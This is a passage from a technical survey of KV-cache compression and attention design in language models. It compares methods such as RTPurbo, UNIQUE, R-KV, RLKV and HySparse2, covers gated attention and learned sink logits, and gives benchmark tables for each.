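|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.78 | 39.45 | 38.44 |
| Six question-answering tasks | 33.9 | 33.4 | 29.9 |
| Two code-completion tasks | 37.8 | 38.9 | 45.0 |

Question-answering scores fell by 3.5 points, which the overall average does not show because code completion improved. Liu and colleagues also chose $\omega$ by its LongBench score, which slightly favours their method. Retrieval heads are not neatly grouped into separate layers, so treating all heads in a layer the same way restricts some that the model needs for distant text.

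### RTPurbo and brief retraining

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes RTPurbo, which adapts the model itself to restricted attention. The method treats about 15% of query heads as retrieval heads. To find them, the team places the same passage at both ends of a long document and measures each head's attention from the second copy to the first. The other heads keep four sink tokens and the latest 8,192 tokens.

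Retrieval heads keep the full cache but read only part of it during decoding. RTPurbo shortens their queries and keys from 128 numbers to 16 and uses these to estimate the attention weights with less computation. It then selects just enough tokens to cover an estimated 90% of each head's attention. On a 64,000-token text, one head needed 21 tokens and another 24,621. A fixed limit of 4,096 tokens lowered the average RULER score at this length from 85.5 to 70.5.

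RTPurbo trains in two stages of about 600 steps each. The first uses about 30 million tokens to train the 860,000 parameters that shorten the queries and keys. The second adjusts the model's own weights so that its next-token predictions match the original model's. This stage uses about 180 million tokens, but only 1.2 million of them count towards the loss. RTPurbo therefore trains on less text than PruLong, but it changes the model's weights.

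The table gives results for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. RazorAttention has the same share of retrieval heads but needs no training.

| Test | Full cache | RTPurbo | RazorAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 53.80 | 54.24 | 52.98 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 89.65 | 90.0 | 88.69 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 86.23 | 85.49 | 85.11 |

RazorAttention comes within 1.3 points of RTPurbo on every test, so the main benefit of training at these lengths is that retrieval heads can read less without lowering accuracy. A reasoning version of the model scored 86.67% on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the same as with full attention. Reducing the share of retrieval heads from 15% to 10% cut accuracy on one mathematics test from 88.2% to 79.3%, while raising it to 30% brought no gain. All the tests used Qwen3 models.

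At a million tokens, RTPurbo was 9.36 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 2.01 times as fast in decoding. At 32,000 tokens, it was 2.83 and 1.47 times as fast, respectively. Zhou and colleagues measured a single attention layer, so these are not speedups for the whole model.

The prefill figure also seems too high for a typical layer. Retrieval heads still use full attention in prefill and make up 210 of the model's 1,536 query heads. If every layer had that share, skipping comparisons could make attention at most about 6.6 times as fast at a million tokens. The measured layer may have had fewer retrieval heads than average, or RTPurbo's program may be more efficient than the one it replaced.

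Zhou and colleagues report a "memory sparsity" of 85% to 88% at 64,000 tokens, based on the entries that heads select at one step. The stored cache shrinks by less than that, because retrieval heads keep all their other entries for later steps.

### Keeping the whole cache but reading only part

With selective reading, the model keeps every entry and selects which ones to read at each step, which avoids the risk of deleting something needed for a later question. *UNIQUE* (Deng, Ling and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that does this without relying on head types.

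UNIQUE divides the cache into pages of eight tokens. For each page, it stores the average of the keys and one number for how widely they vary. At each step, it scores page $p$ for the current query $q$:

$$\text{score}(p) = q \cdot \text{mean}_p + 0.5\,\lVert q\rVert\,\text{std}_p$$

The second term keeps a page's average from hiding one important key. Suppose the query has length 1 and all keys point in its direction. A page of eight keys of length 2 scores 2. A page with seven keys of length 0 and one of length 10 averages only 1.25, but its spread of about 3.3 raises its score to 2.9, so it ranks above the first page. The model then computes exact attention over only the highest-scoring pages.

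On RULER texts of 32,000 tokens, UNIQUE scored 90.78 with Ministral-3-8B-Instruct while reading 512 tokens per step, compared with 93.15 for full attention. H2O, which evicts entries from the cache, scored 56.00 with the same limit. On one needle task, H2O scored 0 and UNIQUE scored 99.6. Selective reading did less well when the answer depended on the whole text. On a task that asks for the most common words, UNIQUE scored 62.9, compared with 88.5 for full attention.

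Attention was up to 11.4 times as fast at 32,000 tokens, and decoding as a whole was 5.3 times as fast. Deng and colleagues measured the second figure on a 16-layer model serving 80 texts at once, where reading the cache takes much of the time.

The size of the page summaries helps explain why attention didn't speed up more. The selected tokens make up 1.6% of the cache, but UNIQUE also has to read each page's summary, which is its average key, and this adds another 6%. Reading about 8% of the data could make attention at most 13 times as fast. Storing the summaries also takes about 6% more cache memory than ordinary attention uses.

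An older method of this kind, Quest, ranks pages by the smallest and largest values in their keys. In the LongBench tests by Yang and colleagues, Quest stored the whole cache and read about 6% of it, while DuoAttention stored and read about half. With Qwen3-8B, Quest scored 36.76, almost the same as DuoAttention.

### Which cost each method reduces

DuoAttention and PruLong can help when a prompt does not fit in GPU memory, because they evict cache entries during prefill. Evicting them after prefill is too late, and selective reading frees no memory. If the cache fits but decoding is slow, selective reading can save more time, and it keeps the whole cache available for later questions.

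| Method | Peak memory in prefill | Prefill computation | Cache stored in decoding | Cache read per token | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, H2O | Little or no saving | No saving | Reduced | Reduced | None |
| DuoAttention, PruLong | Reduced with chunks | Reduced with chunks | Reduced | Reduced | Gates only |
| ZigzagAttention | Similar to DuoAttention | Similar to DuoAttention | Reduced | Reduced, with one attention pass per layer | Uses DuoAttention's gates |
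| RTPurbo | Not reported | Reduced | Reduced only where no retrieval head needs the entries | Reduced in all heads | About 1,200 steps, including changes to the model's weights |
| UNIQUE | No saving | No saving | About 6% larger | Greatly reduced | Optional |

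## Do the same heads matter when a model reasons at length?

Most tests of cache compression give the model a long prompt and ask for a short answer. A reasoning model may instead receive a mathematics problem of 200 tokens and write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Most of the cache's growth then comes from the model's own output rather than the prompt, as *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out. In *R-KV*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes 32,000 tokens on a hard problem and needs 4.1 GB of cache for them.

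Evicting entries once, after the prompt, does little to limit this growth, so a program has to evict repeatedly while the model writes. Errors can also accumulate, because if an eviction removes an intermediate result, the model may write a wrong step and build later steps on it. Passkey tests can't detect this, because their answers are only a few words long.

### R-KV and repeated text

Reasoning models often repeat themselves. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a model had to work out 10% of 30 students and kept returning to its conclusion that three students were leaving early. Repeated passages tend to attend strongly to one another, so SnapKV, which ranks tokens by recent attention, kept many copies of the same thought. R-KV subtracts a penalty for redundancy:

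$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda) R_i$$

Here $I_i$ measures the attention that token $i$ receives from the last eight tokens, and $R_i$ measures how similar its key is to the other cached keys, leaving out the most recent near-copies. Cai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. R-KV gives every head the same budget and deletes the entries with the lowest $Z_i$ after every 128 new tokens.

The Llama model lost no accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 1,024 entries per head, or 34% of its average output length. On the AIME 2024 competition, its outputs were about five times as long, and 1,536 entries per head, or 10% of the average length, were enough. Each percentage is the fixed budget divided by the average output length, so it overstates the compression of short answers. For example, a 900-token answer fits within the budget and isn't compressed at all.

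### Loops and endless reasoning

*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One is an instruction-following version that answers fairly briefly, and the other, Llama-3.1-8B-R1, learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. With a full cache, both solved nearly the same share of MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. Shrinking the cache with R-KV or DuoAttention made the reasoning version much worse, while the instruction-following version stayed fairly stable. The two versions differ in training as well as output length, but their similar full-cache scores make a difference in ability an unlikely explanation for this gap.

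The two methods also led to different failures. With R-KV, the model tended to fall into repetitive loops. In one example of a loop, a model repeatedly wrote that 1,111 is 7 × 11 × 13, although that product is 1,001. With DuoAttention, the reasoning stayed more coherent but often reached the output limit without a solution. That limit was 8,192 tokens on most tests, so some of these attempts might have succeeded with a higher one.

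### How RLKV finds reasoning-critical heads

Du and colleagues' own method, RLKV, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards for its results. It judges a head by whether the model still reaches correct answers when that head has less cache:

1. Each KV head gets a gate like DuoAttention's, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
2. The model writes four answers to a mathematics problem with the gates in place.
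3. Training compares each answer's reward with the average of the four, then adjusts the gates to make the better answers more likely.
4. As in DuoAttention, a penalty pushes all gates towards zero.
5. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep a full cache. The others keep 16 initial tokens and the latest 64.

This training can collapse. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, comparing them gives no information, but the penalty still lowers the gates. Once the gates are so low that the model rarely succeeds, nothing raises them again.

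RLKV prevents this in two ways. It trains on 3,000 problems that the model already solves with a full cache, so failures mostly reflect the restricted attention and successes stay frequent. It also changes the weight of the penalty with the average reward $\bar r$:

$$\beta' = \begin{cases} \beta\,(e^{\bar r}-1) & \text{if } \bar r > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For Llama, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the weight is 1.72$\beta$ when all four answers are correct, 1.12$\beta$ when three are, and zero when two or fewer are. Training took 22 to 40 GPU-hours per model.

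### How much cache RLKV saves

Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-R1, Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 and Qwen-3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, programming and four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Llama's accuracy after removing 40% or 60% of the cache.

| Method | MATH-500, 40% / 60% removed | AIME 2024, 40% / 60% removed | MBPP, 40% / 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 83.0% | 36.7% | 62.6% |
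| RLKV | 84.6% / 78.0% | 40.0% / 20.0% | 63.8% / 51.8% |
| DuoAttention | 81.6% / 69.0% | 20.0% / 6.7% | 60.6% / 40.4% |
| R-KV | 77.8% / 56.8% | 13.3% / 10.0% | 29.4% / 14.6% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so RLKV's apparent gain there is a single problem. R-KV does far worse than in its original tests. Du and colleagues let R-KV's budget grow with the text, so short answers were compressed too, but they found this generally helped it.

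RLKV is reported to cut the cache by 20% to 60%, depending on the model and task, while keeping accuracy within about three points of the full cache. For mathematics and programming the cut was usually 40%, and only Qwen-3-4B-Thinking on MATH-500 reached 60%. When RLKV removed 80% of the cache, none of the three models solved any AIME problems.

Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 tolerated less compression. With 60% removed, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 87.8% to 71.4%. Du and colleagues attribute this to its larger groups, in which seven query heads share each KV head, compared with four in the other models. In the earlier RazorAttention example, 48% of groups of four contained a head that needed a full cache. With groups of seven, the share would be 68%. The test included only one model with large groups, so other differences between the models could also contribute.

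The largest speed-up, 2.06 times, came from removing 60% of Llama's cache while one GPU worked through MATH-500. The freed memory let the GPU handle 375 problems at once instead of 150, but accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%. With 40% removed, the speed-up was 1.56 times and accuracy did not fall. In a separate comparison, letting restricted heads keep twice as many tokens raised accuracy with 60% of the cache removed to 80.4%, compared with 80.8% for the full cache.

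### Are these heads different from retrieval heads?

Du and colleagues compared RLKV's heads with DuoAttention's retrieval heads by restricting the heads on each list in order, starting with the highest-ranked. In the Llama and Qwen-2.5 models, accuracy fell much faster when they restricted RLKV's heads than when they restricted the retrieval heads. Restricting RLKV's heads mostly caused loops and wrong answers, whereas restricting retrieval heads mostly caused overlong reasoning. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, restricting either set of heads had a similar effect on accuracy.

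This is good evidence that the rankings differ in two of the models, but not that they pick out separate kinds of head. Du and colleagues do not count how many heads the lists share. Retrieval heads also matter for reasoning, since masking them had already made models miss details of a question when they wrote out their steps. KVZip, which chooses heads by attention scores rather than reasoning success, also beat RLKV on MBPP in Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, scoring 63.8% against 55.2% at 60% removed.

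The comparison on mathematics favours RLKV because it was trained on mathematics, with outputs of at most 8,192 tokens. Its advantage also extended to other tasks. On reasoning questions with about 64,000 tokens of input and 60% removed, Llama scored 45.3% with RLKV and 35.3% with DuoAttention, compared with 49.3% with the full cache. But all three models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the choice of heads doesn't change with the task.

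### Keeping the question in every head

In RLKV's tests, restricted heads lose access to the mathematics problem as well as to old reasoning steps. Their 16 initial tokens cover only the standard instruction that opens the prompt, and the problem soon falls outside their window of 64 recent tokens. Some heads may therefore appear critical because they can still access the problem. This affects the test scores more than it affects the choice of heads, because restricted heads kept 128 initial tokens during training.

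*Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the question matters. The method keeps the whole prompt in every head and deletes other tokens at random. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 with 1,024 cache entries per head. With the full cache, accuracy is 93.9%.

| How the method chooses tokens | Without protecting the prompt | With the prompt protected |
|---|---|---|
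| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| At random | 45.9% | 87.4% |

Protecting the prompt helps most when a method would otherwise delete it. R-KV already kept most of the prompt, so it gains almost nothing. On the larger Qwen3-32B, random deletion scored 89.1% and R-KV 85.7%, compared with 95.0% for the full cache. On programming problems, whose long prompts take up more of the budget, random deletion scored 80.6% with the same model, below the 83.4% of TriAttention, which predicts future attention.

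Random deletion works because reasoning text repeats information that later steps need and because each head deletes different tokens. To test how heads share information, Wang and colleagues planted a number in Qwen3-4B's reasoning and controlled which of the eight sets of KV heads kept it. The model recalled the number in 3% of trials with the best single set, 60% with two sets and 99% with all eight. Only three sets held a usable trace alone, so heads do specialise, but recall depends on the combination of sets.

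A fact that appears only once is harder to preserve. When Wang and colleagues stated a passcode long before asking for it, random deletion never preserved it, while R-KV did in 84% of trials. R-KV's redundancy penalty probably helps because it favours tokens unlike the rest.

In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only the prompt and the latest 4,096 tokens in every head. Qwen3-1.7B matched full attention about three times faster, even though no head stored older steps. It did this by writing more tokens in the same time, so the result does not show that each reasoning step was as good.

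### Budgets that change while the model writes

RLKV fixes its choice of heads in advance, whereas *HARD-KV* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) changes each head's budget as the answer grows. Each head keeps enough tokens to cover a set share of its attention, such as 90%, up to a maximum number. As in Ada-KV, heads that spread their attention more widely get larger budgets. HARD-KV keeps the newest tokens in a full-detail window and combines the choices of all the queries in that window before it deletes anything, so one unusual step can't remove a token on its own.

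HARD-KV can use the scores of existing compressors. With R-KV's scores and a maximum of 4,096 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 40.0% to 56.7%, compared with 63.3% for the full cache. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 40.0% to 50.0%, compared with 70.0% for the full cache. With plain attention scores, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 20.7%. The baselines did not protect the whole question, so HARD-KV's gains may come partly from keeping more of it.

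Uneven budgets are awkward for serving software. A simple implementation of them using SnapKV's scores generated 301 tokens per second on AIME 2024. HARD-KV reached 632 by moving the selected entries into regular blocks, but equal budgets were faster, at 806.

*Adaptive Mass-Segmented KV Compression for Long-Form Reasoning* (Yang and Shen, May 2026) divides each head's budget among segments of the text. Yang and Shen found that when all tokens are ranked together, compression can delete whole stretches of reasoning. Their method, AMS, sets segment boundaries so that each segment has received roughly equal attention, which makes segments shorter in heavily used passages. Each segment keeps a minimum number of tokens and gets a share of the remaining budget in proportion to its attention. An existing method then chooses which tokens to keep within each segment.

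Adding AMS to R-KV raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 score from 37.2% to 42.6% with 256 cache entries, and from 52.4% to 60.8% with 1,024. The 60.8% score is above the 52.8% that Yang and Shen report for the full cache. But Du and colleagues measured 87.8% for the same model and problems with a full cache, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored only 47.8% in Yang and Shen's tests. Something in Yang and Shen's set-up apparently lowered the models' scores, so the gains show that AMS improves R-KV under those conditions but don't show that it preserves a model's full ability.

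### Agents with many turns

An agent alternates between reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a program compresses one turn, there is not yet any evidence of which information from it later turns will use.

Liu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKV*, tested this with a compressed cache that carried over from turn to turn. On multi-turn tool-calling tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 52.0% with a full cache, 37.0% when R-KV kept 4,096 entries and 13.0% when it kept 2,048. Queries point in different directions when the model reasons, calls a tool or reads a result, so scores based on the latest queries are too low for tokens that matter in another phase. AgentKV therefore stores recent queries from each phase and scores tokens against all of them. It reached 48.0% with 4,096 entries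 but only 22.0% with 2,048.

AgentKV changes which tokens are kept, but not which heads keep a full cache. Du and colleagues did not test RLKV on agents and name doing so as a next step. A tool result may appear only once, like Wang and colleagues' passcode, so heads chosen using self-contained mathematics problems may not be the ones an agent needs.

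## What happens when sinks and head roles are designed in before training?

The compression methods described so far all start from finished models, whose attention sinks and head roles developed during ordinary training. Developers can also plan for both before training, by giving each head a way to switch off without using the first token and by choosing which layers can access distant text. Several recent open-weight models have both features.

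### Three kinds of off switch

The weights of ordinary softmax attention sum to one, so a head that should add nothing usually attends to a token with a near-zero value vector. One alternative is to put an extra term in the denominator. The zero sink that Xiao and colleagues tested adds 1. A *learned sink logit* adds $e^{b_h}$ instead, where $b_h$ is a number that each head $h$ learns during training:

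$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The extra term takes a share of the attention weight but adds nothing to the output, because it has no value vector. Suppose $b_h$ is 10 and the head can attend to 1,000 tokens that all score 0. Together the tokens get only 4.3% of the weight, so the head outputs almost nothing. If one of them scores 12 instead, that token gets 88% of the weight and the head becomes active.

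Because $b_h$ is the same for every token and every text, the head can switch on and off only through the scores of real tokens. The real tokens' total share of the weight also grows with their number. If they all scored 0, 128 tokens would get 0.6% of the weight, but a million would get 98%. A learned sink logit therefore works most easily in a short window. On a long text, the head also has to give irrelevant tokens lower scores.

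The second kind of switch drops the requirement that weights sum to one. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}\, v_j$$

If a sigmoid head gives 1,000 tokens a score of −10 each, their weights add up to only 0.045, so the output is close to zero and no token has to absorb leftover weight. Ran-Milo's proof that one simplified task requires a sink applies only to softmax attention. But if the same tokens each score 0, their weights add up to 500, so a sigmoid head must give strongly negative scores to all the tokens it ignores.

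Gu and colleagues found almost no sinks in sigmoid models of up to a billion parameters. The largest of these models also had no massive activations and remained stable when they trained it further on example conversations. In their small models, another function that gives only positive weights without normalisation also produced few sinks (a rate of 0.8%), with a slightly lower loss than softmax (3.69 against 3.73). These tests don't show what happens in much larger models.

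The third kind keeps softmax and scales down the result. A gate multiplies the head's output by factors between 0 and 1:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W_h x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's normalised vector from the residual stream, $W_h$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. If every factor is 0.01, the output shrinks to 1% of its size, regardless of which tokens the head attended to. Unlike a sink logit, the gate can depend directly on the current token.

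### Where to put the gate

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Alibaba's model developer, Qwen, tested over 30 variants of attention. They compared the variants mainly in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward parameters for each token. These models had 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The team also trained 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

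A gate on each head's output worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Gating the values lowered it to 5.820. Gates on the queries, on the keys or after the final output matrix barely helped, giving between 5.98 and 6.02. The extra parameters do not explain most of the gain. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for 16 more query heads per layer lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with a single factor per head added only 1.6 million and reached 5.792. Gating increased running time by less than 2%.

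Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The first is that the value and output matrices are consecutive linear steps, so together they can do no more than a single matrix of limited rank. A gate between them makes the combination non-linear, but a gate after both does not. The second is that the gate can reduce the values it multiplies to almost nothing. Its factors averaged 0.116, and most were near zero.

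The next table helps to separate the two. The last column averages the largest activation in each layer.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| On each head's output, one factor per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, same factors for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
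| On the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, same factors for every token | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, factors between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate in the last row can never close by more than half. It left the first-token sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Removing sinks is therefore not the only reason that gating helps. The sink disappears only if each head has its own gate that responds to the current token and can close. This strongly supports the no-op explanation, since the model largely stops using the first token once a head has another way to switch off.

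The value gate reduced massive activations almost as much as the best gate did, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. That agrees with the earlier evidence that a sink does not require massive activations.

The first token still receives 4.8% of attention in the models that the paper's title calls "attention-sink-free". Evenly spread attention would give it about 0.2% on a text of 4,096 tokens, the length used in training. Fesser and colleagues' vision models are another reason for caution, because gating removed their no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

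### Stability and longer texts

In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues made the feed-forward blocks narrower to offset the parameters added by the gates. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gated model did slightly better than the one without gates, with a perplexity of 6.130 against 6.180 and a score of 70.2% against 69.1% on school mathematics problems. Its training was also steadier, with far fewer sudden jumps in loss.

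The gates made a much larger difference to stability at high learning rates. In a 48-layer model, doubling the maximum learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. When the team trained on a trillion tokens with larger batches, the model without gates failed completely at the higher rate, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding an extra normalisation after each block also prevented the instability in the first setting. This fits their suggestion, because the normalisation keeps huge values out of the residual stream.

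To handle long texts, the team continued training the 3.5-trillion-token models on sequences of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, which rescales the rotary position encoding. The table shows average scores on RULER.

| Text length | No gate | Gate | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
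| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Within the trained length, gating made little difference, so the sink itself did not seem to harm the use of long texts. The large gap appeared only after YaRN was applied, including at 32,000 tokens, a length the models had handled well before. Qiu and colleagues think this is because a sink depends on a particular match between queries and keys, which the change in position encoding disturbs, while a gate does not use positions. They have no rigorous explanation, and the result comes from one pair of models. A developer who trains on the full target length may see a much smaller benefit.

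### Which open-weight models have an off switch?

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head in these models has a learned sink logit, a bias in the denominator of its softmax that allows the head to attend to no token at all. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, so these biases add only 2,304 parameters. The card doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the bias.

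Xiaomi copied this design for MiMo-V2-Flash because, according to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), learned sinks greatly improved models in which many layers have a short attention window. In such a layer, the first token soon falls outside the window, and Gu and colleagues had found that the oldest token still in the window does not become a sink in its place. Without a learned sink, the heads would have no obvious place to put unneeded attention.

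The Qwen models use gates. *Qwen3-Next Accelerates* describes an 80-billion-parameter model that combines gated attention with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention stores a fixed-size summary of past text instead of a growing KV cache. For the next generation, Qwen's model cards list 40 layers for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 32 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. In both, one gated-attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers. For Qwen3.6, *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post on the model's page, quotes the same layout as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

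PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes a preview, released on August 26, of Qwen's newest architecture, Qwen4. The architecture pairs Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. It also has a residual stream with four parallel strands and gates that control what each block reads and writes. A gate on writing could suppress an attention block much as a gate on the heads could, though it would act on the whole block's output.

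Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) confirms that the model combines linear and sparse attention but does not mention output gates. Gated attention is well documented for Qwen3.5, but its role in Qwen4 is uncertain.

### Choosing local layers in advance

DuoAttention and similar methods identify heads that can work without distant text. In a hybrid model, each layer's attention range is set before training. In gpt-oss, every second layer has a window of 128 tokens, and the other layers attend to the full text. The windowed layers act like streaming heads, while the others keep the full cache that a retrieval head needs.

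The memory saved can be calculated as before, but counting layers instead of heads. If all 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b kept every token, the cache for a context of 131,072 tokens would take 9.7 GB at two bytes per number. Because 18 of the layers keep only 128 tokens, it takes 4.8 GB. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, only 10 of 40 layers have a cache that grows with the length of the text.

Windowed layers can still pass information in steps. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that each additional layer extends the reach by one window, so 18 layers with windows of 128 tokens could in theory carry information over about 2,300 tokens. Information from further away has to pass through a full-attention layer.

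When whole layers of a hybrid model are assigned their roles before training, long-distance retrieval can develop only in the layers that have access to distant text, and the other layers learn to work without it. ZigzagAttention lost accuracy by treating all the heads in a layer alike, but it started from a finished model whose retrieval heads were already scattered across its layers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash* report found that hybrids with learned sinks could match or even surpass models with full attention throughout.

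A model can still have too few full-attention layers. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) kept full attention in nine of the 49 layers in its version of the MiMo design because accuracy dropped substantially with fewer.

### HySparse2

The HySparse2 design, which Xiaomi researchers published in September 2026, works with five full layers. It divides the 49 layers into two parts:

1. The first 25 layers have one full-attention layer. The other 24 use sliding windows.
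2. The last 24 layers have four full-attention layers. Each supplies its keys and values to the sparse layers that follow it.
3. For every new token, a full layer also selects the 1,024 earlier tokens with the highest scores. The sparse layers attend to these and to the latest 128 tokens.

The full layers in the second part compute their keys and values from the vectors that entered the full layer in the first part. The model can therefore build its entire cache for a prompt after running only the first 25 layers, which greatly reduces the computation in prefill. At a million tokens, prefill needs about a fifth as much computation as it does in the MiMo design.

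This division is less strict than the one between retrieval heads and streaming heads. Only the 24 windowed layers are purely local. The 20 sparse layers can attend to distant text, but they rely on a full layer to find and store it.

Wei and colleagues trained three models with 80 billion parameters on the same data. The earlier HySparse selects blocks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens and runs every layer during prefill. The table gives the cache size for about a million tokens at one byte per number, the RULER-v2 score on texts of 256,000 tokens, and the score on school mathematics problems before the final training stage.

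| Design | Full layers | KV heads in each | Cache | RULER-v2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo design | 9 | 4 | 12.09 GB | 35.7 | 64.4 |
| HySparse | 5 | 4 | 6.72 GB | 32.6 | 64.1 |
| HySparse2 | 5 | 1 | 2.69 GB | 58.5 | 61.9 |

Most of the reduction in cache size comes from replacing four KV heads with one. This shrinks the cache 2.5-fold, even though the single head stores 512 numbers per token and each of the four stored 320. Cutting the number of full layers from nine to five shrinks it another 1.8-fold.

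The retrieval gain is large, and selecting single tokens accounts for part of it. In a separate test on shorter texts, this change alone raised the RULER-v2 score from 49.6 to 56.1. HySparse2 also differs from the other two designs in its head sizes and position encoding, so we can't tell from the main comparison which differences produced the rest of the gain. Results on general ability were mixed, with lower scores in mathematics and reading comprehension but higher ones on some reasoning tests. Wei and colleagues describe full attention in every layer as the strongest design in their evaluation, but they don't print its scores, so it's hard to judge how far HySparse2 falls short of it.

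All three models have output gates and learned sink logits in their windowed and sparse layers. The experiments do not test the two separately, so it is unclear whether a model benefits from having both.

### Which later methods still make sense?

StreamingLLM's rule of always keeping the first four tokens has little purpose in a layer trained with a short window, because the layer already works after those tokens have left the window, and a learned sink logit needs no cache entry. An engineer adding a window to an ordinary model still needs the rule because learned sinks require further training, as *Sliding-window beats linear attention* points out. The rule may also remain useful in full-attention layers that have a gate or a sink logit. Gating left a small amount of attention on the first token, and deleting four entries saves too little to justify the risk.

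In a gated model, attention to the first token doesn't reliably identify idle heads, because a head can attend strongly to an ordinary word and still add nothing if its gate is closed. Eviction methods that rank tokens by attention weight, such as SnapKV and H2O, would still keep that word's cache entry in that head. Multiplying the weights by the gate's factors could correct this. Since the gate depends only on the current token's vector, a program could also compute the gate first and skip the head when the gate is closed. This would save cache reads and arithmetic, but the cache would still have to be stored because a later token might open the gate.

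Head-wise compression can still apply to the full-attention layers if they have several KV heads. In gpt-oss-120b, each full-attention layer has eight. If half of them could work with only sinks and recent tokens, the cache for 131,072 tokens would fall from 4.8 to 2.4 GB. For a single user, this would lower total memory by only about 3%, because the weights take 65 GB. The saving matters more on a busy server, where each additional user needs a separate cache. The heads would also have to be tested again, because layers trained as a model's only source of distant text may have few heads that can work without it.

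HySparse2's cache can't be split by head, because all 64 query heads in a full layer share one set of keys and values. If 15% of query heads needed distant text and were scattered at random, the chance that a full layer contained none of them would be about 1 in 33,000. Deleting an entry would also remove it for the sparse layers that reuse the same cache.

Selective reading fits these models better because it keeps every cache entry. Wei and colleagues suggest adding it to HySparse2's five full layers after pretraining, with a small extra component to find the relevant tokens. This would reduce the work done in the most demanding layers, but the cache would stay the same size. Storing each number in fewer bits could shrink the cache, although the 2.69 GB figure already assumes only eight bits.
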